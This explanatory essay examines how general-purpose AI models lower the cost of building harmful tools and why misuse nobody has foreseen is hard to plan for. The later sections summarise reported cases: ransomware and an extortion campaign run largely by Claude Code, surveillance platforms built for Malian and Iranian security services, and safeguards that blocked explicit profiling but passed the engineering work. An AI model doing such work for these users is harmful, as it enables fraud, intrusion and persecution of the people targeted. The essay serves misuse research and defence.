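# How general-purpose AI models make harmful applications cheaper to build, and how to plan for misuse nobody has foreseen

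## What is a general-purpose model, and what is an "unknown unknown" misuse?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from a very large and varied body of data and can do many different tasks without fresh training for each. People direct it by writing in ordinary language, so one person can build a tool that once needed a team, whether for bookkeeping, fraud or harassment. The companies that develop these models try to stop harmful uses, usually starting from a list of the ones they expect, which leaves out any they did not think of. Engineers and defence planners have long called such gaps "unknown unknowns", and economists draw a related distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

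### From a model to an application

For most of the history of machine learning, a model did one job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, calls this "narrow" AI. Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A narrow model learns from examples of its task and is of little use for anything else.

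Developers build a general-purpose model differently, in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with more examples and with rewards for good answers. A language model works with text, including computer code. An image model makes pictures from a written description. A vision-language model accepts pictures and text together, so a user can ask questions about a photograph.

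Suppose a nature reserve wants to let visitors identify birds from their photographs. With a narrow model, somebody has to collect thousands of labelled photographs and train a classifier that can only name birds. With a vision-language model, a volunteer at the reserve writes instructions telling the model to name the bird, admit doubt if the picture is blurred, and reply in the visitor's language. She adds a little code for a web page that sends the photograph to the model through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Then she connects the reserve's log of recent sightings, so that the reply can include where someone last saw the species. The model, instructions, code and log together make up an application, built without retraining the model. If she changes the instructions and swaps the log for a planting map, she has a guide to the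 reserve's trees, at a small fraction of what a second classifier would have cost.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The distinction matters for misuse because a developer's tests of a model don't cover the applications that strangers will build on it.

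The volunteer could also give the model a goal and some tools instead of a single question. The model might read the sightings every Friday, draft a newsletter and email it to the members. It would then be an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a sequence of actions with little supervision.

When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Bengio and colleagues credit such models with large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. They also point out that the developer cannot recall the weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that nobody monitors how the models are used.

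### Misuse and threat models

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The word "intentional" excludes accidents and incompetence, such as the bird guide mistaking one gull for another. An egg collector who uses the guide to find the nests of a rare species is misusing it. What counts as harmful depends on one's values. Anderljung and Hazell accept that the concept is political, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm.

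The sightings log is as useful to the egg collector as to the birdwatcher. Capabilities and tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use, and they are common in AI. A model that can write spear phishing messages (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipient) can also help filter them out, and a system that finds software flaws helps both intruders and the engineers who fix the flaws. Developers can seldom remove the harmful use without affecting the good one. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they warn that restricting capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

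A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, monitoring its use, or restricting who gets access. Safeguards can block harmless requests or fail to stop harmful ones. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, the filter on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model that people could run themselves, users could turn the filter off with trivial effort.

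To decide which safeguards to build, planners write threat models, which describe who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. These parts correspond closely to what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain, in which an actor acquires the necessary capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm by some route, and other people then respond. The capabilities need not all come from AI. A propaganda campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic as well as convincing text, and the egg collector needs a ladder. For the bird guide, a one-sentence threat model might be that egg collectors could use the sightings log to reach nests in the breeding season and take the eggs. A volunteer who thinks of this threat can keep nest sites out of the log until the chicks have flown, but she has no reason to do so if it never occurs to her.

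### Rumsfeld's categories and Knight's distinction

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known description of unknown unknowns at a press conference on 12 February 2002. In CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asks whether there is any evidence that Iraq has tried or is willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there is no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know; known unknowns, which we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He said this last group tends to be the difficult one.

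Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that engineers already knew the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in the 1950s, before Rumsfeld used it, and AI developers have since borrowed it. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a version of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, and gives an example of each category. His example of a known known is that gravity makes objects fall. His known unknown is the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme; people knew they didn't have this information and might have got it by asking the right questions. His unknown unknown is the attack of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers used airliners as missiles.

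The ability of language models to write phishing messages is a known known. Whether a particular model would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon has been a known unknown. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out such help by testing in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. Nobody can give a current example of an unknown unknown from their own point of view, because writing it down would make it a known unknown. Examples have to come from hindsight or from misuses that somebody else hasn't thought of.

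The category is easy to abuse, as reporters in the room noticed. One asked whether the Iraqi link was itself an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. Another objected that the question had been about evidence he knew of, so the answer was not unknowable. The objection seems right, and it also applies to AI. Unlisted misuses probably exist, which is a reason for some general preparation but isn't evidence for any particular misuse. Anyone who names a particular misuse has made it a known unknown and must support it like any other claim. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it isn't happening. Rumsfeld had sat with Graham on a commission on ballistic missile threats, whose members worried that some intelligence briefers were doing this. Some countries' missiles turned out to be more advanced than the briefers had thought.

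Eighty years earlier, the American economist Frank Knight had divided the subject differently. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) reserves "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that we cannot. With risk, we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fires. An insurer of ten thousand houses does not know which of them will burn this year, but it knows roughly how many will and can charge accordingly. The doubt mostly disappears over enough cases, which is why Knight wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". With uncertainty, we have no such group of cases because the situation is nearly unique. Knight wanted to explain business profit, and he traced it to this unmeasurable kind.

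A bank with years of records on card fraud faces something close to risk in this sense. A developer about to release a model with abilities that no earlier model had faces uncertainty, because there is no group of similar past releases to count. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes this objection to laws that sort AI systems by risk, arguing that no one can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome for some AI technologies. Knight observed that people facing a unique situation still express their opinion as odds and act on it as they would on any other probability. A developer may likewise guess that a certain misuse has one chance in fifty of happening this year, but has no record to base the guess on.

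Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on whether a well-founded probability is available, while Rumsfeld's distinction between known and unknown unknowns depends on whether anyone has asked the question. Some writers roughly equate the two, treating known unknowns as risk and unknown unknowns as uncertainty. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), for example, describes a World Bank report that reserves "known unknowns" for risks with a known distribution. Rumsfeld's Iranian example does not fit that usage, since nobody had a distribution for it. Most of the questions planners ask about AI misuse are also known unknowns with no well-founded probability.

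An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has imagined. Faulkner and colleagues argue in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* that people cannot judge the probability of something they have never imagined. A planner estimating what kind of misuse will cause the next serious incident might divide 100 per cent among fraud, malware and harassment. She should probably add "something else", perhaps at 10 per cent, to record that her list is incomplete, but she cannot use that line to decide which filter to write or whom to warn. Knight mentioned such possibilities only in passing, when he completed his list of factors in uncertainty with occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

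### Four ways a misuse can be unforeseen

A threat model has an actor, a capability, a route and a harm, and a planner can get three right and miss the fourth. Anderljung and Hazell designed their chain to sort countermeasures, not to classify unforeseen misuse, but it shows where a threat model can have gaps.

Planners may fail to foresee the harm itself, as when the developer of an image model has prepared for forged news pictures but has not thought of people using it to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. They may foresee the harm but not how it will be done, as when election officials expect propaganda in articles and it arrives as live conversation, written separately for each voter. They may not foresee what kind of person will do it, as when a company's security team plans for skilled programmers and the malware comes from someone who cannot program. Or they may not foresee what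 a model can be used to do, as when chemists build one to keep toxic compounds out of new medicines and do not consider that someone could use its predictions to look for toxic compounds.

Some of these gaps leave a planner more exposed than others. If only the route is new, defences that act on the harm itself may still work; a bank's limit on large transfers applies however the thief got in. If the harm is new, there may be no defence, because nobody was trying to prevent it. Several entries can also be wrong at once. The economist Thomas Schelling blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations". Rumsfeld took from him the lesson that a country should prepare for an attack by an enemy it did not anticipate, with methods it did not imagine.

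Each of the four sentences above also names someone who failed to foresee. Without that, "unforeseen" has no clear meaning. People disagree even about Rumsfeld's own example, the September 11 attacks. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, notes that Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, treats the attacks as unforeseeable, while others call them a predictable surprise. They may disagree partly because they have different people's foresight in mind. The European Union's AI Act raises the same difficulty. As Fry describes it, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and what that covers depends heavily on who is doing the foreseeing.

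Whether a misuse is unknown also depends on the date. A speaker whose version of the three categories appears on the website of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, said that countries with expensive intelligence services did not learn of some significant events until two, four or six years after they happened, and in some cases as many as thirteen. A complete statement therefore specifies the misuse, the planner who did not know of it, and the date.

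Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three kinds of surprise. Unknown unknowns are events that nobody has foreseen. "Unknown knowns" are events that other people know about but the planner does not. In the third kind, the planner thought of the event but wrongly judged it too improbable to matter. A developer cannot tell the first two kinds apart, since neither appears in the threat model, but somebody else could tell the developer about an unknown known.

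Deliberate misuse falls into Aven's middle group more often than natural disasters or financial crises do. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) uses "unknown unknowns" for events that are unknowable, and a banking crisis may be one that nobody had thought of before it happened. Misuse requires intent, so at least one person has thought of it before it happens, and often that person has talked about it, sold it or taught it to others. A fraud can be routine among criminals and familiar to police and victims even though the developer of the model used in it has never heard of it.

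## Why does a general-purpose model make a harmful application cheaper to build?

A person with a harmful idea needs money, skills and helpers to turn it into a working tool, and many ideas aren't worth the trouble. A general-purpose model greatly reduces some of these needs but hardly changes others.

In a hypothetical fraud, a swindler wants to send beekeepers a false demand for a registration fee, written in each beekeeper's own language, and to answer the ones who write back. He cannot program and knows nothing about bees.

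### What a tool costs

Without a general-purpose model, the swindler would have to collect thousands of official letters and replies and train a model on them, much as the nature reserve would have needed its labelled photographs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. The developer of a general-purpose model has already paid for the data and the training and recovers the money from all its customers, so the swindler pays only for his own use. He still needs any data that the model lacks, such as the beekeepers' names and addresses.

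A current model can also write the code that sends the letters, sorts the replies and keeps the accounts. A person still has to notice when the code fails, and someone who can't program may not see why. Anderljung and Hazell observed in 2023 that malware written with language models was often unsophisticated, though the models made it much easier to create.

A model also supplies specialist knowledge, at least the kind that people write down. It can describe bee diseases and inspection rules well enough for the letter to sound as if an inspector wrote it. The practical skill people acquire in a laboratory or workshop is harder to get from text, and a novice may not be able to tell a right answer from a mistake stated confidently. Translation is even easier to get, since the model can write the letter in dozens of languages, although the swindler still has to find out whether beekeepers in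 each country are used to paying such a fee.

His running costs fall because he no longer needs a clerk to write each reply. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words from one of its models, according to Anderljung and Hazell.

As accomplices, the programmer, the translator and the clerk would each have expected a share, and any of them could have backed out or gone to the police. Anderljung and Hazell expected language models to reduce the need for manual labour in propaganda too, which could increase the number of propagandists. A model that runs on the developer's computers carries some of the same risk as an accomplice, since it may refuse and the developer may notice the misuse. If the model is open-weight, people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it. No model can easily replace a person who contributes something other than words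 or code, such as someone who lets stolen money pass through their bank account.

A swindler who uses a model still has to reach his victims, launder the money and avoid arrest. In other kinds of misuse, the remaining costs are much larger. Someone who uses a model to design a toxin must also obtain the ingredients and produce it, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention apply mostly to chemicals and less to information about them. If materials account for $150,000 of a $200,000 project, even a free and perfect model can save at most a quarter of the cost. We should therefore expect the largest savings where the harmful product is words, pictures or code.

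### When a tool pays

What someone must spend to build a tool before using it once is its fixed cost, F. Let N be the number of times he will use it, v his average gain from each use, and c his running cost for each use. He gains Nv in total and spends F + Nc, so the tool pays when

N(v − c) > F.

He breaks even at F/(v − c) uses.

In the beekeeper fraud, each use is one letter. Most beekeepers throw it away and a few pay. Suppose the average gain is $1.10 a letter and the running cost is 10 cents, so v − c is $1. If the swindler has to hire a team for $200,000, he must send 200,000 letters to break even. If he can build the same tool with a general-purpose model for $2,000, he needs to send only 2,000. If he can reach 30,000 beekeepers and writes to all of them, he loses $170,000 with the team and makes $28,000 with the model.

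A fraud against ordinary bank customers, with ten million possible victims and the same margin of $1, makes $9.8 million when the tool costs $200,000 and $9.998 million when it costs $2,000, an increase of about 2 per cent. That fraud was already worth committing at the old price, whereas the lower fixed cost turns the beekeeper fraud from a heavy loss into a profit.

Costs that the model does not reduce also matter. If a launderer keeps half the takings, and access to each victim costs another 30 cents, the margin drops from $1 to 15 cents. The swindler must send more than 13,000 letters to break even, and writing to all 30,000 beekeepers earns him only $2,500, a small return for risking prison. If c rises above v, he loses money however many letters he sends, even if the tool is free.

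### Why cheap tools lead to more varied misuse

There are many more groups the size of the beekeepers than groups the size of a country's bank customers. How many more projects become worthwhile depends on how quickly the number of possible projects grows as the audience shrinks. Suppose the number of possible projects with at least N uses is proportional to 1/N. Then lowering the break-even point from 200,000 uses to 2,000 makes a hundred times as many projects worthwhile. If the number is proportional to 1/√N, it makes ten times as many worthwhile. The real curve is hard to estimate because criminals don't publish lists of their projects, but the number of worthwhile projects grows whenever some would have a number of uses between the old break-even point and the new one.

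Some projects have only one use, so N = 1 and the tool is worth building when v − c is greater than F. A man who wants to harass a former partner may have no financial motive, in which case v is whatever the harassment is worth to him. He probably wouldn't pay $200,000 for a tool that works on one person, but he might pay for a month's subscription.

Cheaper tools also reduce the cost of a failed attempt. At $2,000 per attempt, someone can try a hundred ideas for what one used to cost, without knowing which will work.

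This makes a planner's job harder. When tools were expensive, she could list the frauds with the most potential victims and cover much of what was worth building. Once the beekeeper fraud is profitable, her list also has to include frauds on beekeepers, stamp dealers, choir treasurers and many other small groups. The person most likely to think of a fraud on beekeepers is someone who knows beekeepers, and AI companies employ few such people.

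Pilz and colleagues expect a similar widening for AI in general. They write that when capabilities reach individuals and small research collectives, the range of uses that people explore may increase significantly, because these groups have broader interests than companies do. This prediction is not based on a measurement, and it covers harmless uses as well as harmful ones. The nature reserve's bird guide, for example, became worth building for the same reason as the beekeeper fraud.

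Misuse can become more varied without causing much more harm. The beekeepers, for example, lose $33,000 in total, far less than the bank customers. But the number of people targeted is a poor guide to the damage when a single use of a tool does great harm, as an attack on a hospital could.

### A harmless example: rebuilding video games

Video-game hobbyists have recently seen such a fall in the work required. Buyers of a commercial game get the finished program but not its source code, and decompiling the game means recreating that code. In the strict form, matching decompilation, the new code must compile into exactly the original program. The website decomp.dev tracked volunteer projects of this kind and hosted tools for them. In October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was shutting down, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community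 Shuts Down*. Encounter wrote that a moderately sized game used to take a number of active contributors years, and that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that works at a basic level. The site closed only partially, disabling its public index and refusing new entries but still tracking existing projects on their own pages, according to Kicevski (2026) in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*.

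The hobbyists Koebler mentions include speed runners looking for glitches to finish a game faster, archivists recreating code that might otherwise be lost, and people who wanted to play an old console game on a PC. Few of these projects would have justified hiring programmers. Other people used the same abilities less innocently. Small game developers told 404 Media, Koebler's outlet, that AI-made clones of their games were appearing regularly. Mostly functional copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products were also in circulation.

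This case is limited evidence. Encounter gave no before-and-after budget for any game, and described many of the new versions as half-baked and barely functional. Some people had used AI to finish the volunteers' code, so their low costs depended partly on years of unpaid work. Matching decompilation also suits AI unusually well, because a program can check automatically whether the new code reproduces the original. The swindler has to send a letter to find out whether it is convincing.

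### How fast prices are falling

In the formula, AI prices are part of c when the finished tool calls a model, and part of F when a model builds the tool.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, a 13-fold drop over a year. In early 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

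The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give a lower estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They also found that running the most advanced models became more expensive, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Someone who needs only what last year's best model could do therefore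 pays far less than last year's price, even though using the best model available may cost more.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) illustrates what such rates would mean for building software. Suppose replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. If the price fell tenfold every year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. By the formula, with a margin of $1 a use, a builder who waited those two years would break even at 500 uses instead of 50,000.

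Benchmark prices probably exaggerate how far the cost of finished work has fallen. Epoch AI notes that some of the cheapest models learn by imitating larger ones, and that these tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and be more brittle elsewhere. One reader, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that a completed job also includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result, so its price must fall more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors cover part of the cost. Both objections seem fair for a business that needs reliable work. But a swindler needs no one to approve his letters, can tolerate a few bad ones, and benefits from the investors' money like any other customer.

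### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody supervises the use of open-weight models, so it matters how far they are behind the best closed models. If the gap were many years, anyone whose misuse required recent abilities would have to use a model run by a company that could stop them.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because leading companies don't always release their best models.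 *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

Open-weight models lag the most capable closed models by 6 to 7 months in skills useful for hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* as of October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

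Hardware costs don't delay access to capable models for long. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Epoch AI also measured one fixed cost in an October 2026 test, in which an open-weight model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

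### Why access widens while the frontier advances

Cheaper AI might be expected to bring everyone to the same level. Pilz and colleagues explain why it usually doesn't. Their model is about the cost of training. A developer invests i dollars in computing power. The hardware determines how many operations that money buys, written f_h(i), and the training algorithms determine what performance p those operations produce:

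p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed sum also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

One illustration of the argument uses a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. The large company reaches it first. As efficiency improves, the smaller company reaches it, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large company has reached higher performance and may have found Capability Y. In practice, large developers tend to have a greater lead than this, because they have also increased their budgets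 faster than anyone else.

Under this model, dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first at a few large developers and spread later. Those developers therefore have a chance to find a capability and warn people before it becomes common. Pilz and colleagues add that a developer that doesn't test rigorously may miss it, and it might then be discovered only after malicious people have access to the AI model. A planner faces new capabilities at the frontier and, later, new kinds of people using the old ones, either of which can lead to a misuse she hasn't listed.

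The basic model assumes that people use only what they can train themselves, but Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper. This matters for misuse because an individual can rent a company's model through an API on the day of its release, or download an open-weight one. The open-weight lags of 2026 reflect this shortcut, and they are much shorter than the time it would take before an individual could afford to train such a model.

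The other qualification is that better performance eventually stops being useful for some tasks. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program brings little benefit. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and smaller actors can catch up with leaders who have reached it. A fraudulent letter probably has a low ceiling. Once a model can write one that deceives a beekeeper, a more advanced model adds little, and the swindler can use whichever is cheapest. The leader's advantage matters more in a direct contest. For example, defenders with the best model may find software flaws before attackers with a weaker one can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model, and that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find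 cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

### Didn't search engines and ordinary software do the same?

Earlier technology lowered many of these costs too. Search engines made specialist knowledge easier to find, email made it almost free to reach a stranger, and a fraudster could already buy software or hire a freelance programmer. The relevant risk from a general-purpose model is therefore its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do as cheaply with existing tools.

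The earlier tools lowered different parts of the cost. Email reduced c, the cost of each message, and one result was spam, the same offer sent to millions of people. Ordinary software reduced F for tasks that its makers expected enough people to want. A search engine finds what somebody has already written, but the user has to turn it into something that works. None of these tools helped much with a project too unusual for anyone to have packaged. The person who wanted it had to program it himself or pay someone who could. A general-purpose model reduces the cost of adapting known techniques to a new purpose, so it may increase the variety of misuse more than the total amount.

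That answer is weaker for people who already had the skills. Programming languages are also general-purpose tools, and a competent programmer with a search engine could always build unusual things. If she could have written the beekeeper tool in a few weekends, her fixed cost was far below $200,000, and a model saves her only those weekends. The hundredfold fall in cost in the example applies to someone who would otherwise have needed a team.

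## What harmful tools have individuals and small teams built?

A general-purpose model helps a builder most when they would otherwise have needed a team, so we learn the most from a case of misuse when we know what the builder could already do. We usually know little about this, because people who build harmful tools don't publish their qualifications, and most detailed accounts come from companies that caught somebody building one with their model.

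The fullest account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they can show what is possible but not what is common. The company sees what people ask Claude to do, but it has to infer who they are, what they already knew and what happened to the code. When it judges that one person did the work of a team, it can't compare that person with a similar one working without a model. Bengio and colleagues also rely on AI companies' own security analyses for their evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks.

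Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of an account. For example, Anthropic describes a long espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European officials, which it links to a known Russian group. It notes that Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, an attack on people using hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks took place, but not Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude contributed to them.

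### Malware and extortion

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can charge for unlocking them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the clearest case of a builder who lacked the relevant skill. A seller in the UK had advertised ransomware on dark-web forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a fuller kit with a control console $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write or fix the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude's help.

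If the seller paid only for a subscription, a sale or two would have covered the cost. But the seller still had to find buyers, and each buyer had to get the ransomware onto somebody's computer. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and considers it capable, but doesn't name a victim or say how many kits were sold. Criminals could buy ransomware before language models existed, so the buyers gained little more than another supplier. The seller gained more, by entering a trade that used to require knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of Windows.

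Anthropic labels both this case and another "no-code malware", but the builder in the other case was a Russian-speaking developer who already knew Windows well and used Claude to write and refine the code. Within two hours of Claude producing the malware, samples were uploaded from Russia, the UK and Ukraine to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the malware may have been in use, although a security researcher or the developer could also have uploaded the samples. This developer probably could have written the malware without Claude but saved time by using it.

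In another case from 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude did much of the hacking, searching for ways in and helping during the intrusions. It also sorted the stolen records and read the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

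In the break-even formula, this tool has few uses but a very large possible gain from each, so a single payment might have covered everything the criminal spent. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. It also doesn't rate the criminal's skill, but a complete beginner could hardly have written the file of preferred methods that the criminal gave Claude to follow. The ransom notes in Anthropic's report are simulations, so readers can't examine the originals.

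Press summaries can make builders look less skilled than they were. The subheading of CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) mentions "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates", which sounds like students working on their own. In Anthropic's account, the two students belonged to a larger group of Chinese-speaking operators. Both were studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. The members seem to have been capable beginners, and Claude let them work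 on a scale that beginners could not normally manage.

### One engineer in place of a department

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako and calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the check for one removed from the dossier feature.

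Claude helped to design and write this software but did not analyse the dossiers. Lakana 360 runs on a language model hosted on the premises, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The ban only stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design and programming.

The platform also depended on access that only a state could provide, above all to the phone networks and the national biometric registry. Anthropic doesn't say how experienced the consultant was. The figure of 25 million is the number of SIM cards within the platform's reach, and far fewer people may have a dossier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also covers the case, but it relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not an independent source.

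Mali might have had such a system without Claude. A platform with millions of targets can justify a high fixed cost, as with the fraud on bank customers described earlier, and a government can hire a contractor. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI lowers the cost of state surveillance without affecting the choice of targets, according to an Axios interview cited by The Next Web. The saving matters most if the service could not have afforded a contractor, but Anthropic doesn't give the service's budget, so we can't tell whether that was the case.

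Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two connected units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces. One, a provincial unit in Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox add-on, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that a member of the unit used to collect the identities of social-media users in bulk. The unit also built tools for matching phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people, and a fake page for capturing national identity numbers. Anthropic says the add-on was put into use but does not say how many identities it collected.

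The other unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, but that figure doesn't separate Claude's contribution from the staff's. With Claude, the unit built a web interface for a shared case-management system whose files recorded people's beliefs, criminal records and social-media accounts. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The state supplied the identity records, the central system and the power to act on a file. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but its safeguards let through many requests for the software.

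Another Iranian actor, either a person or a group, spent even less by using free Claude accounts. The actor wrote a program for spying on Windows computers and made fake pages aimed at people inside Iran who wanted to get around censorship. Anthropic saw the actor use Claude for engineering and testing rather than for live operations, so the case shows that the tools were cheap to build but doesn't show that they were used successfully.

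In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) without state backing attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a particular political movement by name, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data, and published it on the dark web.

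Anthropic says that one person created the whole search engine. Nobody would have packaged such a tool for sale, because few people want a directory of one movement's supporters, and the hacktivist's motive was political rather than commercial. Much of the data came from earlier breaches by other people. The hacktivist also used stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer, so other people paid for the model for a month. Anthropic describes the hacktivist as a low-level activist whom the model raised to the standard of a professional group, but doesn't establish what the hacktivist could do beforehand. Some of the work, including an attack through a previously undocumented flaw in website software, suggests more than a beginner's knowledge.

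### Tools that hold conversations

A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person, and users who ran out of messages had to buy more.

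The studio still needed real people to make the apps seem genuine. They accounted for about a quarter of the profiles, took live video calls and followed users on social media. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for these workers to send, and an image model produced profile pictures. The app studio could presumably have built a dating app without AI, but hiring people to write as 4,700 different characters would have been expensive, so most of the saving was probably in running costs. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the users lost.

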